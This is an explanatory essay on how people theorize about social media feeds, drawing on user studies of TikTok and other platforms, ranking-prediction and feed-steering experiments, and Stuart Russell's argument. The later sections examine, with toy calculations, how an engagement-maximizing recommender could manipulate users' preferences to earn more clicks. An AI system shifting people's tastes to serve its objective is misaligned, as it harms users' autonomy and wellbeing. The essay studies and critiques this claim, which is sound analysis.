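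Something can have a purpose in this sense without having an aim of its own, as a bridge does. But participants treated a platform's purpose almost as a promise by the company. One felt that Facebook had "lost touch with its user-base and its mission, to connect people", and had become more interested in revenue. They wanted to leave but had too many important connections there, so they used it much less instead. The same person did leave Tumblr, a blogging platform, after it banned adult content, because they had valued it as a place to explore sexuality.

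When a change fit what participants saw as the spirit of a platform, they generally tried to adapt, even if the change annoyed them. Most left the platform or used it less when a change violated that spirit. A few who were especially attached to a platform, and had detailed theories of how it worked, resisted. One believed that Facebook had started choosing which friends were worth showing, so they looked up friends they rarely interacted with and liked many of their old posts.

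DeVito chose people who were likely to notice changes because controlling who sees a post can be a matter of safety for them. Other users may care less about a platform's spirit. But the study shows that people judge a ranking system partly by what they think the company owes them, and that this affects whether they bother to learn how the system works.

### A mirror with an interest in you

For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 students in early 2021 about TikTok, at three Californian colleges and universities. Most thought the algorithm learned who they were from what they watched, and they judged it by how accurately it reflected them. One student was pleased that TikTok mixed her interests in theater, horses, education and a particular kind of humor. But she was tired of Instagram's Explore page because it was still full of Disney posts from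 a phase she had left behind.

Another participant compared the algorithm to a Pokémon that turns into whoever it meets: "So the algorithm is just you. Or it's just trying to be you." The participant first describes a mirror, then suggests that the algorithm has an aim. Participants disagreed about what that aim was. Some described an obedient "people-pleaser" who liked to accommodate them. One thought it gave people what they wanted in order to "keep you there." Another compared it to someone who changes personality with everybody they meet, which seemed more hollow than malicious.

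The researchers prompted these descriptions by asking, "How would you describe the TikTok algorithm if it were a person?" A reasonable answer has to include a personality, and probably some motives. The answers show which characters come to mind, but not whether people think of the algorithm as a character while using TikTok.

The mirror idea affects even people who don't think the algorithm has aims. Some students were uncomfortable when TikTok showed them interests they considered unhealthy, such as snack foods. A white participant noticed that her feed contained mostly white creators and deliberately began liking more videos by Black creators. In the Minnesota workshops that Milton and colleagues ran, people worried that anyone who glimpsed their feed would learn about their mental health. One of Strecker's participants said that letting someone else see her feed would feel "too raw, too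 personal". Cotter and colleagues analyse a video that recommends asking to see a new date's TikTok feed as a test of compatibility.

All this assumes that a feed reflects its user fairly accurately. A feed depends on the user's behaviour, but also on the weights the company sets. If the company raised the weight on comments, the feed could become more argumentative without any change in the user. Users who see the feed only as a mirror would probably look for the cause in themselves. Cotter and colleagues argue that people often do this when an algorithm misjudges them, wondering whether they failed to act enough like themselves.

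### "If you see it, it was meant for you"

Some users find a deeply personal meaning in a recommended post and explain its arrival as a kind of cosmic intervention that works through the algorithm. Cotter and colleagues call this *algorithmic conspirituality*. They adapted the term from "conspirituality", which Ward and Voas introduced in 2011 for a blend of conspiracy theories and New Age belief in which nothing happens by accident and everything is connected.

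In one example, a woman on TikTok tells viewers that they asked her to bring them a reminder when they needed it. She says they are going through a transition, have dormant talents and shouldn't live in fear. She points out that the video has no hashtags, caption or music, as if only some deeper connection could explain how it reached them. One viewer, who had stopped working a month earlier and was worried about money, called the timing "immaculate". Another found TikTok's timing scary, and the woman replied that the app was mostly "5th dimensional".

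The missing hashtags prove much less than she suggests. A recommender can still learn who watches a video to the end and show it to people with similar habits. Like a horoscope, the message would also suit many people at almost any time, and viewers it didn't suit had little reason to comment.

Cotter and colleagues chose three videos from about ten they had kept from their own feeds. They were developing a concept, so the videos can't show how many people believe in it, or how sincerely. Some creators may use the format only to get attention, and one of the paper's examples is a sponsored post for a shopping sweepstake.

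Cotter, Ritchart and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 25 TikTok users for *If you're reading this, it's meant for you*. They found what they call "reflexive ambivalence", in which people noticed that they had both a technical explanation and a mystical feeling, and tried to work out how the two fitted together. In Penn State News' *Q&A*, Cotter says that all the interviewees understood, to some degree, that a computational process chose the videos. Some still saw the algorithm as a channel for a higher power, and others didn't clearly separate the algorithm from that power. Most didn't want to believe anything mystical was happening, and one called the idea "goofy". Cotter compares this to reading horoscopes while saying you don't believe in them.

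People leaned towards a divine explanation when a recommendation fitted them extraordinarily well, when they were already emotional, or when they had spiritual beliefs to draw on. Only the first condition has much to do with the recommender. Teaching people how feeds work might not remove the belief, because those who held it already knew the basics.

The term also covers beliefs with nothing supernatural in them. Kanthawala, Cotter and colleagues, in *Algorithmic conspirituality*, define it as the belief that algorithms can know users intimately and deliver personally meaningful messages at exactly the right moment. Someone could fit that definition just by having a very high opinion of the software. Under one of the videos, a viewer who had just had an unpleasant conversation wrote that TikTok must have "heard it all". The viewer was describing surveillance and seemed happy about it.

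### Which signs of a goal does a feed give?

People readily see goals in things that have no mind. In an experiment from the 1940s, nearly everyone who watched a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around described characters who chased and fought each other. Cues that prompt this include movement that seems to start by itself, a face, and contingent response, which means reacting promptly to what someone else does. In a later experiment, one-year-olds followed the "gaze" of a furry object if it had a face, or if it had no face but had beeped and flashed in reply to them. People also tend to see a goal when something meets an obstacle and finds another way to the same result.

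A feed has no body and hardly moves on its own. The closest it comes is sending notifications and recommendations that users didn't ask for. Maria described Spotify as a "little ghost" that appears, tells you that you will like something and leaves, which suggests that an unrequested recommendation can feel like a visit. The software has no face either, though some users in Costa Rica drew one for it. TikTok videos are full of faces, and when a creator looks into the camera and says "this was meant for you", viewers may take it as a message from the algorithm.

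A feed is strongest at contingent response. *Making Sense of Algorithm* (Felaco, 2025) cites research by Taylor and Choi in which TikTok users often found its algorithm highly responsive compared with other platforms' algorithms. The student who was stuck with Disney posts on Instagram said TikTok caught on to what she liked "almost immediately". If response alone can make a faceless object seem alive to a baby, it may be enough to make a feed seem attentive to an adult, although the experiments with shapes and infants didn't test this.

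Obstacles are a more confusing cue. Almost everyone in the Minnesota workshops said that the buttons for refusing content didn't work, and one person found it easy to start getting recommendations on a topic but not to stop them. To a frustrated user, this can look like a system determined to get its way, but it also happens when a program gives a button little weight or ignores it. A system pursuing a goal would have to change its approach when the user resisted, and users who see only their own feed can rarely tell whether it has.

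### Too little intention, or too much

One reading of this evidence is that people miss the optimization because it has no body to draw their attention. The Facebook users in Illinois who didn't know about the filtering fit this reading best, since they attributed its effects to their friends' behaviour. DeVito's participants all knew some automatic process was at work, but one just called it "internet magic". Among those with simpler theories, only one talked about adapting to an algorithm, and the rest talked about features, options and privacy settings. When DeVito asked for examples of changes to algorithms, slightly under half the answers described changes to visible features instead.

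People who picture the algorithm as a mirror or a trainable machine know that it learns their tastes, but may never ask what objective the learning serves. None of this shows that the algorithm's lack of a body is why people overlook the objective. Company secrecy or a lack of interest would have the same effect.

The opposite reading is that people credit the system with too much knowledge and intent. Pablo said that Spotify always knew what he wanted, and one of the Californian students said that TikTok could read your mind. People who believe in cosmic timing make the strongest claims of this kind. These claims look exaggerated, given how rarely people engage with recommended posts. A user can easily swipe past many poor recommendations and remember the one that fitted.

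The workshops fit this second reading less well than they first appear to. Participants attributed plenty of intent to companies but very little understanding to the software. They said it had no sense of the "emotional weight" of a post and couldn't tell whether someone watched a video with satisfaction or rage. Apart from the suggestion of malice, their description is fairly close to how a feed works.

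Both readings can be right, even about the same person, because they concern different mistakes. Someone who says "the algorithm is just you" overstates how much information the system has about them and leaves out what the company built it to do. The evidence for the first mistake seems stronger, since people in several countries made such claims unprompted, about more than one service. The evidence for the second is mostly indirect, because a person who doesn't mention engagement in an interview may still know about it.

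Few studies seem to measure directly whether people attribute goals to a feed. The interviews and workshops were small, and several of them encouraged participants to talk about persons or motives. Felaco was more cautious and kept the word "algorithm" out of the situations discussed with 50 young Italians, but was studying awareness, not goals. French and Hancock's large surveys come closer because two of their four theories, the rational assistant and the unwanted observer, describe the feed as a kind of person. But someone can agree that a feed is like an assistant without believing that it wants to help.

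A better test would ask people to predict what the feed will show when the two beliefs imply different answers. Suppose a user would enjoy one video more, but the company would earn more from showing another. Someone who thinks the feed serves the company should expect the more profitable video, while someone who thinks it reflects the user's tastes should expect the more enjoyable one.

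## How well do folk theories predict what a feed does?

Researchers have asked people to predict the order of posts in a feed, but not whose interests that order serves. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people in the United States an unfamiliar feed and asked them to work out how it was ordered.

Each participant saw one of 25 rankings, with about 50 people per ranking. The feed showed political posts from Twitter/X with their dates and counts of likes, views, replies and reposts. It started with 12 posts, six from near the top of the ranking and six from near the bottom, and participants could add more. After studying the feed for at least a minute, they answered ten practice questions with feedback and then 30 test questions without it. For each question, they saw two new posts and predicted which one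 the algorithm would rank higher, so random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

The researchers predicted that people would succeed only if a ranking met three criteria at once.

| Criterion | What it requires | A ranking that fails only this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea comes readily to mind when someone looks at the feed | Posts whose punctuation is mostly commas come first |
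| Compact | A person can hold the rule in mind as one idea | Well-written posts rise if they have many likes, and badly written posts rise if they have few |
| Aligned | The person and the software apply the idea in the same way | Posts with the most likes come first, but the software has swapped some posts at random |

None of these criteria concerns how complicated the software is. Hardly anyone thinks of counting commas, though it takes almost no computing. People can recognise a vicious post, even though ranking posts by toxicity takes a large neural network.

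Participants chose correctly 85 percent of the time when their ranking met all three criteria and 54 percent of the time when it didn't. Accuracy was 79.6 percent for the hardest of the five rankings that met all three and 61.6 percent for the easiest of the other 20. Meeting one or two of the criteria gave no detectable advantage.

That is a large gap, but some of it comes from the design. Every question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, and people would presumably do worse on posts ranked next to each other. The alignment result is also partly arithmetic, because if random swaps reverse three pairs in ten, even someone who knows the rule perfectly will score 70 percent.

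The researchers decided themselves which rankings counted as compact, and an earlier version of the study shows how much that can matter. There, people did better than chance at predicting a ranking by likes divided by views, which the researchers had classed as not compact. The researchers found that other features of the posts happened to produce a similar order, and accuracy fell when they chose posts without those coincidences. They then dropped the ranking from the 2026 study, partly because a rule that combines two measures was a borderline case. Their explanation for the earlier result is plausible, but the theory is still more convincing for extreme cases than for borderline ones.

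### "It must be engagement"

Participants also described the rule they thought they had seen. Among those whose ranking did not depend on engagement, 44 percent said it did. Other common mistakes were naming the time of posting (19 percent) or a post's partisan leaning (17 percent). Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that closely or completely matched the real rule, and 125 of those 133 had a ranking that met all three criteria.

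People who had the rule completely right answered 97.5 percent of the questions correctly, so applying a theory was easy compared with finding it. Those who had it completely wrong averaged 55 percent, but a few did far better. One woman always put the shorter post first and scored 87 percent, although her feed ranked posts by a formula combining likes, reposts and views. Two others, whose feed ranked posts by words like "I" and "we", got nearly everything right by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old.

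These coincidences matter outside the laboratory because the visible signs of popularity usually rise and fall together. In the feed ranked by likes, sorting the test posts by replies, reposts or views gave the same answer every time. Someone who believed that reposts determined the ranking would never have made a mistake and would have had no reason to change their mind.

### Why a real feed is harder

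Few of the 25 rankings are used on real platforms, where a post's score usually combines many weighted predictions. Popowski and colleagues think people readily suspect that such a feed ranks posts by engagement but don't know what mix of actions the platform counts as engagement, so the ranking fails on compactness and alignment.

The researchers accept that people can bundle likes, reposts and views into a single idea of "engagement", but knowing that a feed favors engagement usually isn't enough to predict which of two posts will rank higher. With the weights that X published in August 2026, a 10 percent chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as 125 seconds of predicted viewing. A user who correctly believes that both replies and viewing time count still has no way to guess their relative weights. Penalties for repeated authors and checks for spam make predictions based on engagement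 even less reliable.

Users may also be unable to see the information they need to predict what a feed will do. The counts under a post show what other people did, not what X predicts this viewer will do. A user who goes by those counts is relying on a quantity that is only related to the prediction, as the woman with the short posts was.

The experiment left out personalization, and its rankings never changed. Popowski and colleagues suspect that people find the idea "it picks what I like" easy to think of and apply. That idea would help someone predict that a football fan will see football, but not which of two football clips will come first. Real users also have months to learn and friends to discuss their feeds with, while these participants had about 20 minutes.

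The study suggests why people hold several theories at once. More than 50 participants said they had begun with a simple rule, then added another factor after getting a practice question wrong. One began with the time of posting, added engagement, and then wondered about political content. People who ended up with a list of factors almost never said how the factors combined. Such a list is hard to refute and nearly useless for prediction, because whichever post comes first, something on the list will favor it.

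Users of real platforms may be doing this when they believe both that a feed follows their likes and that it shows whatever the company wants. They can use whichever theory fits the latest surprise. This is probably good enough for someone browsing to pass the time, but less so for someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery and needs to know exactly what the platform treats as inappropriate.

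### Steering a music player

Ordinary users seldom need to rank two strangers' posts and are more likely to want to know what will happen if they like something, skip it or search for it. A theory that fails at ranking posts can still help them predict the effects of these actions, much as the valve theory of thermostats gave people workable habits.

People do act on such theories. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The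 rest got no new information. The player actually chose every song in both sessions at random.

Participants who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The mention of the buttons in the instructions doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because the group told about listening time also rated fewer songs than the group told nothing, even though its instructions didn't mention ratings. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped more songs within five seconds and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment in the session to get better songs later.

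Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47 percent described doing so on real platforms. That figure is rough, because the question supplied examples and ChatGPT sorted the answers, with results that varied a lot between runs. Some people used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated by the band Blink-182, hoping to hear similar bands.

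The experiment shows that people change what they do when their beliefs about the algorithm change, even if the algorithm stays the same. Because the songs were random, it can't show whether any of this steering works.

### Getting rid of a topic

TikTok is a better test of whether steering a feed works, because there are studies of both what users try and what happens when researchers try it on controlled accounts.

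In *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users who had struggled with unwanted videos. Several blamed a single search. One said a friend had borrowed their phone to look up a health problem, and videos about antibiotics had kept coming since. Others suspected that they had left a video looping while distracted, or that their friends' viewing had influenced their own feeds. Nine of the 14 tried to get rid of a topic by scrolling past it as fast as they could, and only two used the "Not Interested" button. Many felt that nothing worked, which the researchers call "algorithmic persistence".

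Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, compared skipping videos with pressing the button in TikTok's mobile app. They trained an account to receive videos on one topic, then copied its viewing history to new accounts by replaying the messages that the app had sent to TikTok. Any later differences between the new accounts should therefore come mainly from what each one did next.

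In one trial, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them within two seconds, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was about the same as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The researchers then ran 15 longer experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Marking videos "Not Interested" worked clearly better than skipping them in ten of the experiments, and there was no reliable difference in the other five.

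The people who scrolled away quickly were right that this sends a signal, but most of them had overlooked a stronger one. The option for sending it is easy to miss because TikTok users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that these results are consistent with the reports of users who said the controls failed, including nearly everyone in the Minnesota workshops. At 16 percent, a person who watches 200 videos will still see 32 about the unwanted topic. Some topics are also so common that they never vanish. In an earlier phase, an account that skipped everything still got 17 cooking videos out of 200. A user who expects the topic to disappear will count each of these videos as a failure, and can't see how many more would have appeared otherwise. The test accounts were also more persistent than most people would be.

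The researchers next had some accounts start watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 experiments, accounts that had only skipped then got significantly more of it than matching accounts that kept skipping. The same happened in five experiments for accounts that had used the button. The researchers call this a relapse, which fits someone who is trying to avoid betting videos and gives in. But it doesn't show that a refusal on TikTok stops working by itself, because these accounts had given new evidence of interest.

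The theory about a single search is harder to judge. The account in the first cooking experiment searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then watched every cooking video in its feed. Cooking made up 44.5 percent of the next 200 videos. A topic can quickly fill much of a feed, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the watching that followed.

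### Likes, follows and watching

Many users believe that they train TikTok with likes. The evidence on how much likes count has changed with the date and the method.

An older source is the viewing histories that 347 TikTok users obtained under European data protection law and donated for Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues' *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023). The argument for using donated data is that automated accounts lack the variety of real people. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues used these histories to estimate what share of a person's first thousand videos were recommended because of that person's known interests. They counted a video as personalized if, for example, it shared a hashtag with a recent video the user had liked or watched to the end. After allowing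 for chance matches, they estimated the share at 30 to 50 percent.

If that is right, users who attribute every video to something they did will often be wrong, because TikTok shows many videos to find out whether the user likes them. But hashtags describe content only roughly, and some of the unexplained videos may have matched tastes that the hashtags didn't capture.

The same study identified liking and following as the main drivers of personalization. Users with the most personalized feeds had liked 14 percent of their videos, compared with 3 percent for those with the least personalized feeds. But the method partly produces this result, because the more videos a person likes, the more likely later videos are to match a liked one and so count as personalized, even if TikTok ignores the likes.

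*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier tests with automated accounts in January and February 2025 and found a different order of effects. Watching a video for longer now had the strongest effect, ahead of following its creator, and likes had an effect only when the account liked videos on consistent topics. But when the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, while most of the likes and follows were missing. Data from ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gaps, although TikTok did record likes made in the app. Likes may therefore have seemed weak partly because TikTok never received them. The study by Kaplan and colleagues used the app but didn't test likes, so it can't settle the question.

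Mosnar and colleagues also found a limit on what any theory could predict. When two new accounts in the same country behaved identically, the hashtags on the videos they were shown overlapped by only about 10 percent on average.

### When the feed seems to agree

Suppose a woman believes that liking videos makes TikTok show her more of the same kind. She likes videos about pottery, more pottery appears, and she concludes that she was right. But she probably also watched those videos to the end, which could have had the same effect. If she uses the website, her likes may not have counted at all. To test her belief, she would have to like some videos and immediately swipe away, and watch others in full without liking them, which few people would do on an entertainment app.

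Acting on a theory also changes the data the recommender learns from. The listener who hated the Blink-182 song left a record of having liked it. If more punk followed, the trick would seem to have worked, but the system might also play more songs like the one the listener hated. When many people use likes as instructions, a like doesn't always mean that someone enjoyed something.

Cen and colleagues point out that this can also mislead a company. If likes go up when a platform tests a new algorithm, users may be pressing the button more often because they dislike the new recommendations and want different ones. The company could easily conclude that they prefer the new recommendations.

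A folk theory is even harder to disprove when it leads people to avoid an action than when it leads them to take one. Some participants in the music study said they avoided clicking on things that interested them because they expected to see too much of the same afterwards. If that doesn't happen, they can credit their caution, but they never learn what one click would have done.

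## Why might maximizing engagement reward changing the user?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that recommenders train their users, much as the listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated was trying to train a recommender. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about the danger of giving powerful machines the wrong objective, and it uses social media feeds as an early example. Russell argues that a system built to maximize clicks can do better if it tries to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it only shows people what they already like, because it is easier to find items that a predictable user will click.

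He makes the argument in a single paragraph. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system maximizes clicks.
2. What it shows people affects their preferences.
3. People with some preferences click more than people with others.
4. The learning process can find this out.
5. So the system will move users towards the preferences that produce more clicks.

Russell's argument requires only an incentive, not malice. A system has an incentive to change the user when doing so would raise its score on the objective. In a 2022 interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell said that the algorithm "doesn't know that human beings exist at all". To the algorithm, each person is just a record of what the system showed them and whether they clicked. He also thought the companies hadn't intended the effect, whereas some people in the Minnesota workshops suspected platforms of deliberately harming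 them.

The usual scores don't penalize a system for changing its users. Carroll, Russell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still score well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

### Ten rounds with one user

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recommender can show a user one item per round, either mild or strong. Strong items might be angrier politics or spicier recipes. At first, the user clicks mild items with probability 0.3 and strong items with probability 0.2. Each strong item the user sees raises the probability of clicking strong items by 0.1, up to 0.6.

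| Round | Chance of clicking a strong item | Expected clicks so far, strong only | Expected clicks so far, mild only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The two strategies tie after three rounds, and the strong one is ahead from the fourth round on. Over ten rounds it gets two extra clicks, both because the user has changed.

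A myopic system, which maximizes only the chance of the next click, compares 0.3 with 0.2 and shows a mild item. It faces the same comparison in every round, so it keeps showing mild items. A long-horizon system that can predict how the user responds will accept a small loss at the start to get more clicks later, even if it discounts later clicks heavily. If the rounds never end, the strong strategy is better once γ, the number that sets how much the future counts, is above about 0.52. At 0.52, a click in the next round is worth only about half as much as a click now.

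### Changing the user without planning

If the user instead starts with a 0.31 chance of clicking strong items, and everything else stays the same, the myopic system shows a strong item because 0.31 is more than the 0.3 chance for a mild one. That raises the chance of clicking strong items to 0.41, then to 0.51, then to the limit of 0.6. After ten rounds, the expected number of clicks is 5.43, and the user is twice as likely to click a strong item as a mild one. The system has changed the user as much as a planner would have, although it chose each item only to maximize the chance of the next click.

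Exploration can have the same effect from the original starting point. If a myopic system tries two strong items while exploring, the user's chance of clicking rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Once the system's estimates reflect this increase, it will keep choosing strong items for their immediate reward.

But a myopic system changes the user as a side effect of its choices, and the change can raise or lower engagement. Suppose strong items start with a 0.31 chance of a click and mild ones with a 0.3 chance, but each strong item shown bores the user slightly and lowers both chances by 0.02. The strong item always has the higher chance, so the myopic system shows it every time and gets 2.2 expected clicks over ten rounds. Showing only mild items would have gotten 3.0, and a planner would avoid this mistake.

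Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, describe how such side effects could spread through a population. A recommender shows popular items more often, which makes them more popular, and people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Users' tastes may become more alike and easier to predict, even though nobody intended it.

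Evidence that a feed changes its users doesn't show that the system planned to change them. Even a platform that uses only myopic systems may change its users.

### Clickable users and predictable users

Russell's argument often treats how likely people are to click and how predictable they are as the same quantity. In the interview he first describes people becoming "more susceptible to clicking", but later says that "it's predictability that the algorithm cares about". According to 80,000 Hours' *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media companies*, the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma* made a similar claim, that algorithms try to shift what people believe and enjoy so that it is easier to predict what will keep them on the site.

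A user who almost never clicks is very predictable. The table compares four users, assuming that each user's chance of clicking is the same for every item shown. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing "click" or always guessing "no click", whichever is more accurate for that user.

| User | Chance of a click | Clicks per 100 items | Correct guesses per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never clicks | 0.01 | 1 | 99 |
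| Sees mild items in the example | 0.30 | 30 | 70 |
| Sees strong items after changing | 0.60 | 60 | 60 |
| Clicks nearly everything | 0.95 | 95 | 95 |

A system that maximizes clicks does best with the user who clicks nearly everything and worst with the one who almost never clicks. That second user is the best one for a system that maximizes predictive accuracy. In the worked example, raising the user's chance of clicking from 0.3 to 0.6 doubled their clicks but made them harder to predict.

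Russell's version works better if "predictable" means that the system can predict which items a person will click. Imagine two people who would each click half of all the videos on a site. One clicks every football video and nothing else, and the other clicks at random. The recommender can get a click every time from the football fan, but only half the time from the other person. Predictability helps here because there are videos the fan will reliably click. If the fan lost interest in football and clicked nothing, the fan would be just as predictable but would produce no clicks.

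A company that sells predictions has a different incentive, which is to make those predictions accurate. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes a platform that predicts what users will do and then pushes them towards the prediction before anyone checks its accuracy. If it predicts that someone won't click, it gains by discouraging clicks. An ordinary feed involves both accuracy and engagement, because its model is trained to predict accurately but its ranking function favors high expected engagement. Russell's argument is therefore clearest when it is about clicks.

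The third premise, that some preferences produce more clicks, seems likely. Carroll and colleagues give two possible reasons. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people who are fairly neutral. But comparing enthusiasts with everyone else wouldn't prove that changing someone's taste changes how much they click, since the enthusiasts may have been heavy clickers already. Proving it would take an experiment that shifted the tastes of randomly chosen people and measured their clicks afterwards.

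### What does the system maximize?

X and Facebook score posts on many actions, not just clicks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), Russell recounts an exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun had argued that nobody would be stupid enough to put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell brought up clicks, LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using them years before because they were the wrong objective. Russell took this as proof that a company can make that mistake.

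It also suggests that companies can notice the mistake and change the objective, though the new one may have the same problem. The argument works just as well for watch time or comments, but the system would favor a different kind of user in each case. It would be rewarded for turning people into arguers if comments had a high weight, or into people who can't stop watching if watch time did.

Penalties for negative feedback could weaken the incentive to change users. With X's August weights, a 1 percent chance that someone would press "not interested" lowered a post's score by 0.43 points, almost as much as a guaranteed like would raise it. If strong items annoyed people while changing them, the strategy might not be worthwhile. The penalties would only discourage changes that people notice and dislike at the time.

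The period over which the system adds up its score also matters. In the book, Russell defines click-through as the probability that a user clicks on the items presented, which gives the system no reason to sacrifice a click today for more clicks later. In the interview, he adds that the algorithm learns to maximize the long-term rate of clicking. This further claim may be true of some platforms but not others. To test the first premise properly, researchers would need to know the full objective, including its weights and time horizon, and any rules that override it.

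### New preferences or new information

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but he was surprised by the claim that this was already happening and asked for evidence.

Freitas-Groff's doubt was partly about what counts as a change in preferences. Suppose YouTube introduces someone to a channel that is new to them, and they go on to watch every new video. YouTube had an incentive to make the introduction, which made the viewer's behaviour more predictable. But the viewer may want the same things as before and now know where to find them. He took Russell to be making a stronger claim, that algorithms change what people want even when their environment and information stay the same.

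The user in the worked example may have developed a taste for strong items, discovered that they were better than they looked, or formed a bad habit. The system gets the same clicks in all three cases, so its incentive is the same. But most people would object much more to a platform that gave them a bad habit than to one that told them about a good channel. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, attribute the regret many people seem to feel about their time on platforms to the assumption that what users do shows what they want.

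In the discussion under Freitas-Groff's post, Ozzie Gooen called the line between preferences and information thin, and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on. He has a point, since political views usually combine beliefs about facts with values. Still, a rough test seems possible. Researchers could show one group a month of strong items and give another group samples and accurate descriptions of the same material. If both groups then picked from the same menu and the first group chose strong items more often, better information would be a less convincing explanation for the difference.

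*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that behaviour and preferences influence each other, so getting someone to act differently may affect what they want later. Ashton and Franklin cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's recorded answers, and many then changed their views to match. This shows that stated views can be surprisingly flexible, but the researchers deceived people about their own opinions, which a feed doesn't normally do.

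A change in the feed is weaker evidence that the user's preferences have changed. As *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out, the data behind a recommender can be biased even if preferences never change. For example, a system that has shown someone mostly cooking videos will have plenty of records of them watching cooking, so it may keep showing it and narrow the feed even if the person's tastes stay just as broad.

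*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, has a similar ambiguity. It studied a platform's temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds, and engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that ordinary learning can make the effects of a brief intervention last. But the paper also suggests using such campaigns to discover "latent preferences", so the recommender may have found preferences that users already had rather than created new ones.

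### Would the gain be large enough to find?

Freitas-Groff also objected that changing people is hard. He expected any gain from making them more predictable to be much smaller than both the noise and the gain from showing them things they were already likely to click.

His point about existing tastes is strong. The recommender in the example had nothing better than mild items with a 0.3 chance of a click. Suppose it searches further and finds something the user already clicks with probability 0.55. Ten of these items earn 5.5 expected clicks, against 5.0 for ten strong ones. The strong strategy now takes 20 rounds to catch up instead of three. If the search finds something the user clicks with probability 0.6 or more, changing the user never earns more clicks.

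*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, includes a model in which engagement rises without any change in users' tastes. A better recommender stops suggesting a popular default to people who would prefer another title, so more of them find something to watch. A rise in engagement alone is therefore poor evidence for Russell's argument.

But a system can both serve people's tastes and change them. Even after finding the best match for a user's current tastes, it could still increase engagement by changing those tastes. The incentive disappears only if no change the system could bring about would produce more engagement than the best match, or if the losses along the way would outweigh the gain.

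Whether noise hides the effect depends on how many people the system learns from. Suppose each strong item raises the chance of a click by only 0.001. Over ten items, the change adds 0.045 expected clicks to the 2.0 that the user would have made anyway. Luck typically moves one person's total by more than a full click, so nobody could see the effect in a single user. It would stand out in an average over 20,000 users, provided most of them changed in the same direction. If strong items attracted half the users and repelled the rest, the two effects would cancel out in the average.

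With such a small effect, the strong strategy would take 201 rounds to catch up with the mild one. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day might see that many videos in a day, but the changes in the user would have to last, and the system would have to connect a click on one video with a video it showed 200 videos earlier. It would also need data that includes strong items, because it can't learn their effects from showing only mild ones.

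A company's own testing could also favor changing users, apart from anything the model learns. If the company tests two versions of a feed for a year and keeps the more engaging one, it may pick the version that changed its users, without anyone knowing why that version did better. Russell makes a related point in the interview, that companies face pressure not to change a profitable algorithm.

A commenter called reallyeli suggested a simpler explanation for feeds full of extreme politics: people click on extreme content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and this makes them more extreme. Freitas-Groff said he favored that explanation too. This is what happens in the example that starts at 0.31, where the system changes the user but gains nothing from planning the change.

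The same commenter proposed a test to tell the explanations apart. Researchers would let the system choose between an item that people are likely to click and one that they are less likely to click but that polarizes those who do. If the system kept showing the polarizing item despite the lower chance of a click, and wasn't just exploring, that would suggest it was choosing items for later payoffs. Researchers can easily run this kind of test in simulation, but only with users whose responses they have made up or estimated from data.

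### From clicks to extremism

The argument so far doesn't determine which way a feed will push people. If knitters clicked more than anyone else, maximizing clicks would reward turning people into knitters. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. He allows that die-hard centrists may also reliably click on some articles, but finds it hard to imagine what those would be.

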